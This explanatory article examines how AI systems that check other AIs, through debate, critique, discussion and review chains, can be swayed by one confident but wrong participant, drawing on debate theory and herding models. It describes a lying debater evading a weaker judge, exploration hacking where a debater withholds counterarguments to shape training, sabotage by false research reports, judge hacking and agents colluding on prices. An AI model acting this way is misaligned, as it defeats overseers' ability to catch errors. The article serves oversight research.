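# Persuasion cascades in AI oversight: can one convincing but wrong AI sway the AIs that check it?

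## How AIs are used to check AIs, and what a persuasion cascade is

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write, decide and do. A check may happen just before someone uses the output, or during training, where the checker's verdict becomes the reward that shapes the system's later behavior. Other AI systems now do much of this checking, and they often argue with one another or read one another's conclusions before the verdict. This can lead to a persuasion cascade, in which one AI makes a wrong claim convincingly, another accepts it, a third gives in to the first two, and the error passes the check with what looks like general agreement.

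### Why people hand the checking to AIs

People cannot read everything that AIs now produce. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that an AI reviews every pull request at OpenAI. A pull request is a change to shared code proposed by a programmer or an AI. By October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many changes were skimmed rather than read properly. After a team of AI agents began reviewing nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change.

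When a program can check an AI's work, the volume of work is manageable. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days while working toward the proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents reproducing such a proof. No mathematician has to read those lines, because they are in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in the quantitative social sciences, where some of the assessment calls for human judgment and even an expert would struggle to assess the whole directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already pointed out in *AI safety via debate* that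 an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person judging it to notice.

If people cannot check an AI's work, having an equally strong AI check it only moves the problem, because they cannot check the second AI either. Research on scalable oversight therefore tends to leave the verdict to a judge that people have more reason to trust, either a person or an older, weaker model, and to have stronger AIs search and explain for the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next. They set up a small version of this, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the mathematics of a model that soon surpassed it during training.

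The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI and its checker. A checker weaker than the AI it checks can still be useful, because finding a fault may take much less work than writing faultless code. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. But a weaker checker has to rely on explanations from more capable systems, and some of those explanations will be wrong.

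### Four arrangements

The arrangements differ in which AIs read what and which gain by disagreeing, but the same invented example can illustrate them all. An AI coding agent proposes a change to a shop's payment software. It deletes a permission check from the refund function, noting that an earlier check already covers the same cases. That is true of every route through the program except an old one that nobody uses any more, and a customer who found that route could refund any order to themselves. Three AIs review the change. Reviewer A states with complete confidence that the deleted check was redundant and the change is safe.

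In adversarial debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who can be a person or an AI. Each AI is rewarded for winning, and one's gain is the other's loss. In the version Irving and colleagues described, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge therefore considers only the line of attack and defence that the debaters chose to follow, not every possible argument.

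In Kenton and colleagues' version of debate, one AI, Alice, solves a problem, another, Bob, argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both texts but neither side's private reasoning. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1. Reviewer A would therefore argue that the refund change is safe, and Reviewer B would do well only by convincing Reviewer C that it is not. The surest way to do that is to name the old route, since Reviewer C can check it. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, so Reviewer C would hear only from Reviewer A.

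A critique followed by a verdict is shorter than a debate. One AI gives an answer, a critic looks for faults in it, and a judge reads both and decides. The critics in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) received a question and an answer and returned comments attached to quotations from the answer. To test the critics, contractors inserted bugs into code, then rated the critiques on how much they covered and whether they made up faults. Longer critiques covered more but were also more likely to make up faults. A critic rated this way does well by being right and doesn't have to disagree with the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly allows the critic to endorse or reject the proposed answer. In its tests, a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a longer debate. Bob, in the experiment above, is also called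 a critic, but Bob's reward rises only when Alice's falls, so that arrangement is a debate.

Cooperative discussion has no opposing sides and usually no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model answered a question separately. Each copy then received the others' answers and was asked to update its own after considering them. Most of the tests used three copies and two rounds, and no copy was rewarded for sticking to its answer. On arithmetic problems, one model alone was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among separate answers 69.0%, and the group after discussion 81.8%. Du and colleagues also remarked that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers. In the refund case, all three reviewers would first write an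 opinion alone. Reviewers B and C, who might be uneasy about the deletion, would then read that Reviewer A considers it harmless.

Many later papers have kept the name "multi-agent debate" for this kind of exchange, so "debate" now covers both adversarial debate, which rewards a participant for disagreeing, and cooperative discussion, which does not. The difference affects how much agreement counts as evidence. Reviewer B's agreement is some evidence that the refund change is sound if Reviewer B stood to gain by sinking it and still found nothing to say against it. It is hardly evidence at all if Reviewer B merely came to agree after reading Reviewer A's opinion. A good result for one arrangement therefore does not transfer to the other, and Elasky and colleagues carefully distinguish the two. It is also disputed whether rewarding opposition helps. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail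 and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative incentives in a mathematical model. In that model, competitive debaters send messages that give the judge no useful information, while collaborators who point out what the others missed do best.

In a review chain, AIs work one after another. The shortest chain has two models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model writes a program and another reviews it, as a second engineer would before accepting, editing or rejecting a change. Anthropic's agents search for bugs in parallel, then check the results to remove false alarms, then rank the bugs by severity. A reviewer late in a chain often sees an earlier verdict along with the work, and usually gains nothing by overturning that verdict. Reviewer B would open the refund change with Reviewer A's "safe" already attached, and Reviewer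 C would see two approvals.

Working systems mix these forms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that hunted for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents talked on a shared forum, reviewed one another's findings and submitted them to a separate arbiter agent for a decision.

### What counts as a persuasion cascade

In a persuasion cascade, others adopt one participant's wrong claim because of how that participant argues for it or who already accepts it, and each adoption makes the next more likely. Suppose that Reviewer B reads Reviewer A's confident note and approves without tracing the old route. Reviewer C may have doubts, but must now weigh them against two colleagues' approvals. If C also approves, the refund change has three approvals that rest on a single, mistaken examination of the code. This is similar to the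 older idea of an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, even if nobody argues for those choices.

The closest published work is *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which reports simulations of small social networks of 18 to 42 AI agents. The experimenters instructed one or two agents to promote a policy position and measured the other agents' positions after each of ten rounds. In networks with two rival persuaders, agents who saw a persuader's posts tended to shift their positions in the next round. Posts passed along by other agents, who had not been told to persuade anyone, had a smaller but measurable association with such shifts. Because the policy questions had no correct answers, the simulations show how influence can spread indirectly, but not whether an error would spread the same way.

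Persuasion can enter a checking scheme in three ways. One is when a debater persuades a judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges, and in two of them the judge checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken. The judge summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony, when it should have verified it. Reviewer C would make the same mistake if it accepted the word "redundant" without opening the file.

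Influence can also pass from peer to peer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted AI agents after they had read their peers' answers but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. For one model, among agents that later changed their answer, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers. So after reading Reviewer A's answer, Reviewer B may settle on its own before writing much of its reasoning.

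Finally, an earlier reviewer can influence a later one, and a bare verdict can be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a wrong label as if it came from a previous round. The label flipped 10.18% of judgments that had been correct and blocked 48% of the corrections that the judges would otherwise have made. In a separate test with numerical scores, earlier scores had less influence on code review than on any other task. That is mildly reassuring for the refund case, but it may not carry over, because the earlier scores in that test were all low and Reviewer A's mistake is a favourable verdict. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of almost exactly that mistake, in which an early agent classes a breaking change as safe and misleads every later stage. The paper describes this as a risk in a proposed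 design, not as something observed. A single reviewer can also be influenced by its own earlier verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI grading reviewers' comments on scientific papers concluded that one reviewer had read the wrong paper, then repeated nearly the same reasoning for each of that reviewer's remaining comments.

### What only looks like one

Three wrong approvals can occur without any persuasion. Reviewers A, B and C might be copies of one model, each working alone, and all miss the old route because the model has a blind spot there. Their errors would then be correlated without any influence between them, and the conditions for such errors are common. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the same underlying model writes and reviews code at OpenAI. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave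 their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Telling this apart from a cascade requires a comparison with agents that never read one another's answers. Batra and colleagues gave the same three copies of a model the same questions for the same number of rounds, but removed the peers' answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common when the copies could read each other's answers. Only that difference is due to influence. Hiding Reviewer A's verdict from the others might remove it, but would not fix a blind spot that all three share.

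Collusion is also different, because colluders serve a common aim at someone else's expense. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game with a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Reviewers B and C would be colluding if they had spotted the old route and approved the change anyway, whereas in a persuasion cascade they approve it because their own assessment has changed. The definition of a persuasion cascade applies whether Reviewer A is dishonest or merely mistaken.

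A judge can also be wrong without having been persuaded. If Reviewer C misreads the refund function and approves it, and would have done so whatever Reviewer A had written, then Reviewer A did not persuade it. A cascade starts when somebody else accepts a claim because the judge did, so winning over one judge is not enough. For example, Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a critic with no word limit soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is judge hacking, which means winning through a judge's systematic mistakes rather than by being right.

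Researchers disagree about what to do about Reviewer A. Irving and colleagues would reward an opponent for attacking the approval, because they hypothesize that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to fear that AIs that see one another's choices will spread an early error, since the AIs it tested herded far more than people do and corrected themselves less. Others would keep the reviewers apart and count their votes. Choi and colleagues, as cited by Batra and colleagues, found that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to discussion, which gives this approach some support.

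## The case that opposed debaters expose a persuasive lie

Irving and colleagues would set Reviewer A against an opponent that must be equally capable. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question. Where it is true, persuasive skill should not help a liar much, because the opponent is just as skilled and can also point to something true.

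To keep the two sides equal, they suggest self-play, in which copies of one network train against each other, as programs have done for chess and Go. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They also consider letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns. That should make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute in front of a judge.

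Neither debater has to lie. Unlike lawyers, who must argue their client's side, debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters do often assign one debater the wrong answer, to test whether honesty would win. A debater can say that a question is too hard, and the judge should reward it if it can show that nobody could do better. After training, the debate may not be needed. Irving and colleagues would let the system simply give its answer, since it should have learned to choose answers that survive attack.

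### One false total among 1,024 numbers

Suppose the shop keeps a list of 1,024 refunds that total $51,200. Alice, an AI, claims the total is $51,300. The judge can add two numbers and look up one refund, but doesn't have time to add up the whole list. Bob, the opponent, has added it up. He asks Alice for the totals of the first 512 refunds and the last 512, which are actually $25,900 and $25,300.

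At least one of Alice's answers must be false, because two true answers would add up to $51,200 and the judge would notice. Alice might give the correct $25,900 for the first half and claim $25,400 for the second, or add part of the extra $100 to each. Bob picks a half with a false figure and asks for the totals of its two halves, which have 256 refunds each, so Alice again has to give at least one false answer. After ten halvings, one refund remains. Alice has to say that it was $148, and the judge looks it up and finds $48.

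The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, whereas adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. Without Bob, the judge could pick a half at random each time, but if the whole error is in one refund, the chance of reaching it is 1 in 1,024. Bob knows where to look, and the judge doesn't have to trust Bob, because if Alice had given the true total, the last refund would have matched Alice's figure whichever halves Bob disputed.

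Alice's eloquence makes no difference because the verdict depends on one entry in a list. The refund change from the earlier example can be divided similarly. Reviewer A claims that every route to the refund function passes through an earlier check. If that is false, at least one route skips the check, and Reviewer B can keep narrowing the group of routes that contains it until Reviewer C has a single old route to read.

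Arithmetic is a favorable case, though. Alice could spread the $100 evenly across the refunds, making each one wrong by just under ten cents. A judge who can read the exact entry would still catch this, but one who has to estimate, as people do on most questions worth debating, might not.

### How far a weak judge can reach

In Irving and colleagues' version of this game, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous limit. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are about a million trillion trillion candidates. Halving that range 100 times leaves the judge a single number, which is easy to test.

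They generalize the point with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. The judge is a fixed program, H, instead of a person. H can make only quick checks, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If a debater may show H a proposed solution, H can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. An opponent's reply moves H up another level in this hierarchy of problem classes, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

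The proof is short, because every problem in PSPACE already has the form of a debate. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement (x₀) such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H accepts. Similarly, a novice watching two strong programs play Go could not say which opening move was best, but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about the opening.

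The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater makes the best possible move at every turn. That requires unlimited computing power and training good enough to find the best strategy. The judge must also make no mistakes on the easy steps. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not be the limiting factor.

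They worry that each of the assumptions could fail. Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not, and people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so the first to lie again could win for a while.

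Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two debaters could see a handwritten digit but the judge, an image classifier, could not. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, so a liar benefits from being able to change its claim. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment tested selective evidence rather than false statements.

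### How little the judge has to read

People arguing in ordinary language do not divide their claims as neatly as Alice does. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019, mostly on tricky physics questions. The honest debater should in theory lead the judge to the flaw, but the dishonest one ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion back to the most convincing part of the case. Even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

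They responded by focusing each round on a single disputed claim. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of its opponent that cannot confer. A lying debater must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest side a fixed account to attack, or risk having its copies contradict one another. This seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is thought to be larger.

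*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of cross-examination to work out how much a judge has to read. Applied to the list of refunds, Alice would write out all 1,023 additions that lead to the total, and Bob would name one that is wrong. Bob needs ten bits, or yes-or-no digits, to pick out one addition among 1,023. The judge reads those ten bits, then the two numbers being added and Alice's sum. For a calculation made up of s elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

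Their main theorem is that this works for everything debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and they put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. The theorem fixes the rate of growth and not the exact number, so a hard problem might take 40 or 60, which is still a tiny fraction of a million. They also prove that nobody can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs about 20 even with the help of random choices.

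This counts only what the judge reads, not the work of the debaters, who again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues list as an open problem whether the result holds when the debaters' power is limited. They also leave open whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

### What honesty costs the debaters

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power hides a serious problem. In the prime-counting game, the honest debater has to know how many primes lie below an enormous number, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of digits. If an honest reply needs that much computation and a lie does not, the honest debater will lose in practice, even though it would win with unlimited computing power.

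Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this problem for a large class of questions. If an AI needs T steps to solve a problem without having to convince anybody, the honest debater in their protocols needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, whereas in the 2018 scheme that number could grow with T. In the conference version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) call this a formal guarantee that "it is easier to tell the truth than to lie".

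The basic protocol is the halving game, played on a computation instead of a list. Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step remains, which the judge checks.

People answer the same question differently, so a more elaborate protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find such a flaw. A single debate is guaranteed only a 60% chance of giving the right result, but repeating it and taking the majority outcome raises that chance.

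The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance that people answer yes to each question shifts by at most δ, the chance that the final answer is yes shifts by at most K × δ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the judge has little to do when K is small. If the conclusion depends on every judgment at once, K can be as large as T and the saving in human judgments disappears, for much the same reason that a judge who could only estimate would miss $100 spread thinly over 1,024 refunds.

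The guarantee also covers only reasoning that people could in principle have checked by reading all of it. It assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and it does not cover a judge who is wrong about some of the questions.

Computer scientists already have methods by which a powerful but untrusted system can prove its work to a weak checker without an opponent, but these methods require a complete mathematical description of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind them fail once some steps call for human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Competition between two debaters gets around this problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover is enough if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments were wrong, because the checker can then sample a few of them.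 They prefer to do without the opponent because debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic.

### Whether every bad argument has an answer

An able opponent can expose a lie only if there is something effective to say against it. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* spells out this assumption, starting from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by our own values, there is always some way to explain to us why. The essay calls such an explanation a defeater. Training an AI to produce defeaters is not enough, because a clever AI can talk people out of good proposals as easily as bad ones. The essay therefore assumes that false defeaters have defeaters too, and so on, so that somebody can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument.

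The justification is that it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could ever describe. This is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that a rebuttal exists. For the debate to work, Bob also has to find the rebuttal in time, and the judge has to recognize it. Bob still loses to an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate, even though it satisfies the assumption.

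Good arguments might also have convincing false rebuttals. The essay imagines two AIs advising someone who has found $100. One suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that people at the office are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge sides with whoever spoke last. If this could go on forever, whoever had the last word would win, and honesty would be only one of several stable strategies. The view therefore also assumes that convincing falsehoods eventually run out. Irving and colleagues note that experimenters can test this by asking judges for their opinion after each statement, and that the debate is not working if opinions are still changing back and forth at the end.

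### What a developer would still have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the AI through debate and keeps training it during use. To call the AI safe, the company would have to show that the debaters play nearly as well as possible, that such play produces errors in only a small fraction of cases, that this fraction stays small during use, and that the setting can tolerate those errors.

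The claim about best play is the hardest to reconcile with a debater that has its own aims. Bob might hold back a good counterargument so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards in this way, but say they do not currently know how to get it. One idea is to stop training Alice, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls. They are also unsure whether ordinary training methods can find the best strategies in a realistic amount of time.

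Even perfect play would lead to the truth only under certain conditions. The debate has to rule out obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues hoped that a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, would do this. That protocol requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not change the overall answer. Buhl and colleagues left the box for evidence of stability blank in the diagram of their argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since proved that, for sufficiently stable problems, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

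The judge may also make mistakes. Random ones should cancel out over training, but systematic ones will not, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the case. A false argument might also use one word in two senses in different places, so that each step looks valid by itself. And some truths may be impossible to defend step by step. A researcher's sense of which project is promising, for instance, may come from long experience rather than from an argument a judge could check.

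Finally, the argument applies only where it would take many errors to do serious harm. For important outputs, such as a finished research paper, Buhl and colleagues would run the debate several times and accept the output only if it passed every time. This guards against chance errors, but a systematic mistake by the judge could recur in every debate. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", but think better techniques could make it much stronger.

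### Why one acceptance should not lead to another

A persuasion cascade grows because each reviewer who accepts a claim gives the next one a reason to accept it. In adversarial debate, by contrast, the more firmly the judge believes a lie, the more the opposing debater gains by exposing it. Suppose the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives nothing, and the judge is 90% likely to side with Alice, who is lying. Her opponent, Bob, can expect a reward of 0.1 if he lets the lie stand and close to 1 if he refutes it decisively, so he gains about 0.9 by refuting it. If the judge were only 60% likely to side with Alice, Bob would gain about 0.6.

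Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided against it. Nobody has a definition of honesty precise enough to reward, so the two might agree on statements that are consistent but false. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a milder change, in which a debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal and the other loses two, to encourage a beaten debater to concede. But a debater who expects false rebuttals may find it safest to concede early, even to a liar. The essay's author later acknowledged that there was little argument for preferring this scoring.

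A debater might still defend an early mistake simply because it was its own. Irving and colleagues suggest bringing in a fresh pair of debaters at each step, so that later debaters have no reason to defend what earlier ones said. But the judge must then assess individual statements in the middle of a debate, which is harder than picking an overall winner.

These incentives make Bob's silence informative enough to act on. Once the debaters are trained, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept Alice's answer without consulting a person, as long as Bob does not point out a flaw.

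## The case that one persuasive participant can carry the rest

In most AI review, nobody is rewarded for exposing a mistake, so a lack of objections is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if reviewers had that incentive.

On this view, checkers who read one another's conclusions are also worth less than the same number of independent checkers. For three agents, Batra and colleagues calculate the effective number as 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. If the agents err independently, ρ is 0 and they count as three. At ρ = 0.5 they count as one and a half, and at ρ = 1 they count as one. Discussion left the agents in that experiment with little independence.

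### How two early approvals can settle the matter

Errors can spread this way even when nobody is persuasive or careless. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out the mechanism independently. Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%, and each person also has a private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so the second person relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice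 and faces the same decision the second did. The same goes for everyone after them, so all 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

The same reasoning applies to a queue of reviewers. Suppose the refund change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer's examination gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts, but not the examinations behind them, and gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the reviewer follows its own examination.

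Reviewer A has only its own examination to go on. Reviewer B either agrees with A or faces a tie, and in both cases follows its own examination, so the first two verdicts reveal exactly what A and B found. Suppose that both approve and that Reviewer C finds a fault. Each finding of "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and each finding of "unsafe" multiplies them by 3/7. For C, the odds are therefore

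7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

or a 70% chance that the change is safe. C approves, as it would have done if it had found no fault. Its verdict therefore adds no information. The next reviewer has the same two findings to weigh against its own and also approves, and so does everyone after it.

If A and B disagree, their verdicts cancel out and C starts afresh. The queue continues in pairs until both members of a pair agree. They are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining cases they disagree, which only postpones the outcome. The chance that the queue eventually locks in on the wrong verdict is therefore

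0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

This usually happens early. The chance that no pair among the first ten reviewers has agreed is only 1.3%.

Now suppose that eleven reviewers carry out the same examinations but vote without seeing one another's verdicts. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them err, which happens about 7.8% of the time. The queue is wrong twice as often, and however long it gets, it does only slightly better than five reviewers voting separately, whose majority errs 16.3% of the time.

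The 15.5% figure also assumes that tied agents follow their own evidence, a rule Banerjee chose to minimize herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues had tied agents toss a coin instead, so B's approval might reflect a finding or only the toss. If examinations are 70% accurate, their formula gives a wrong outcome 24.7% of the time.

Reviewers in this queue copy because that gives them the best chance of being right. Copying deprives everyone further down the queue of information, a harm Banerjee calls a herd externality. Rewarding each reviewer for accuracy would therefore not remove the problem. In experiments with real models in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce their switches from right to wrong, though the promise was only an instruction in the prompt. Rewarding agents for opposing one another has its own problems.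 In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, competing pairs of agents caught far fewer errors than the stronger agent did alone.

Someone reading the verdicts can also be badly misled. If the first eleven reviewers in the queue all approve, they are wrong 15.5% of the time, because their approvals reflect only two findings. A reader who mistook the eleven approvals for eleven separate findings would put the odds of safety at (7/3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1.

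### What a persuasive first speaker adds

In the basic model, one wrong reviewer is not enough to mislead the rest, and the queue's verdict is right about 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a single reviewer. With persuasion, one wrong reviewer can be enough, and the queue can lose its accuracy advantage over a single reviewer.

Suppose that A writes so confidently that the others treat its verdict as 80% reliable, when it is really 70% reliable like theirs. If A approves and B finds a fault, B puts the odds of safety at 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, a probability of 63%, and approves. C knows that B would have approved whatever it found, so C also weighs only A's verdict against its own examination and approves. If A is wrong about the refund change, whether by accident or design, all the later reviewers will be wrong too. The group is therefore wrong 30% of the time, as often as A would be alone.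 This can happen even if the others give A's argument only slightly more weight than their own evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar effect when the first person really is slightly better informed than the rest. Everyone copies this "fashion leader". If the leader were slightly worse informed than the others, the second person would use their own evidence, and everyone after them would do better. Some courts have guarded against this effect. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). This is harder to do with a persuasive AI, because it may only seem better informed, and whoever sets the order would have to know that it was persuasive.

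The reviewers discussed so far understood that some earlier verdicts were copies. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who treat every earlier verdict as an independent finding. The third person counts the first person's finding twice, once directly and once through the second person's verdict. The fourth person counts it four times. The count keeps doubling, so the first finding ends up with about half of all the weight. Eyster and Rabin simulated this in a setting where people could express any degree of confidence and rational people would always learn the truth eventually. The naïve people became completely confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. For rational people who start with even odds, the chance of reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is never more than 1 in 99.

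Naïve readers fit the definition of a persuasion cascade better than rational ones do. In the rational queue, once the first two approvals match, later ones add no information. The reviewers know this, so their confidence stays at 84.5% and a little new evidence can change the verdict. Among naïve readers, each adoption makes the next more likely, and the group becomes harder to correct. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" and shows that it makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy.

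### Why similar models settle on the majority answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of cooperative discussion, where the agents answer all at once and not in a queue. They suppose that a model infers an underlying idea, or "latent concept", from what it reads and then writes an answer based on that concept. In the refund case, one concept might be that the deleted check was redundant and another that the old route depended on it. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the group's previous answers, the probability that the model next writes z is proportional to

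Σ P(z | θ) × P(x | θ) × P(θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

The sum runs over every concept θ, and the probabilities differ between models. The first three factors determine what the model would write by itself, and each answer it reads adds another factor.

Suppose Reviewer C, working alone, favors the old-route concept by 3 to 1. Suppose also that a message calling the deletion safe is twice as likely if the check was redundant as if it wasn't. One such message reduces C's odds to 3 to 2. A second makes them 3 to 4, and C changes its mind. Ten messages would produce odds of more than 300 to 1 in favor of redundancy, even if nine were copies of the first. The formula counts each copy as independent evidence, which is the mistake Eyster and Rabin's naïve readers make.

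Estornell and Liu prove that, as a group of identical models grows, the chance that another round changes its leading concept falls toward zero. If enough answers point to the same concept, that concept alone determines what a model writes next, regardless of the dissenting answers or the question itself. They also consider shared misconceptions, where several models match a certain kind of question to a wrong concept more strongly than to the right one. The group's expected accuracy then falls with each additional model that shares the misconception. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, since models learn from similar data.

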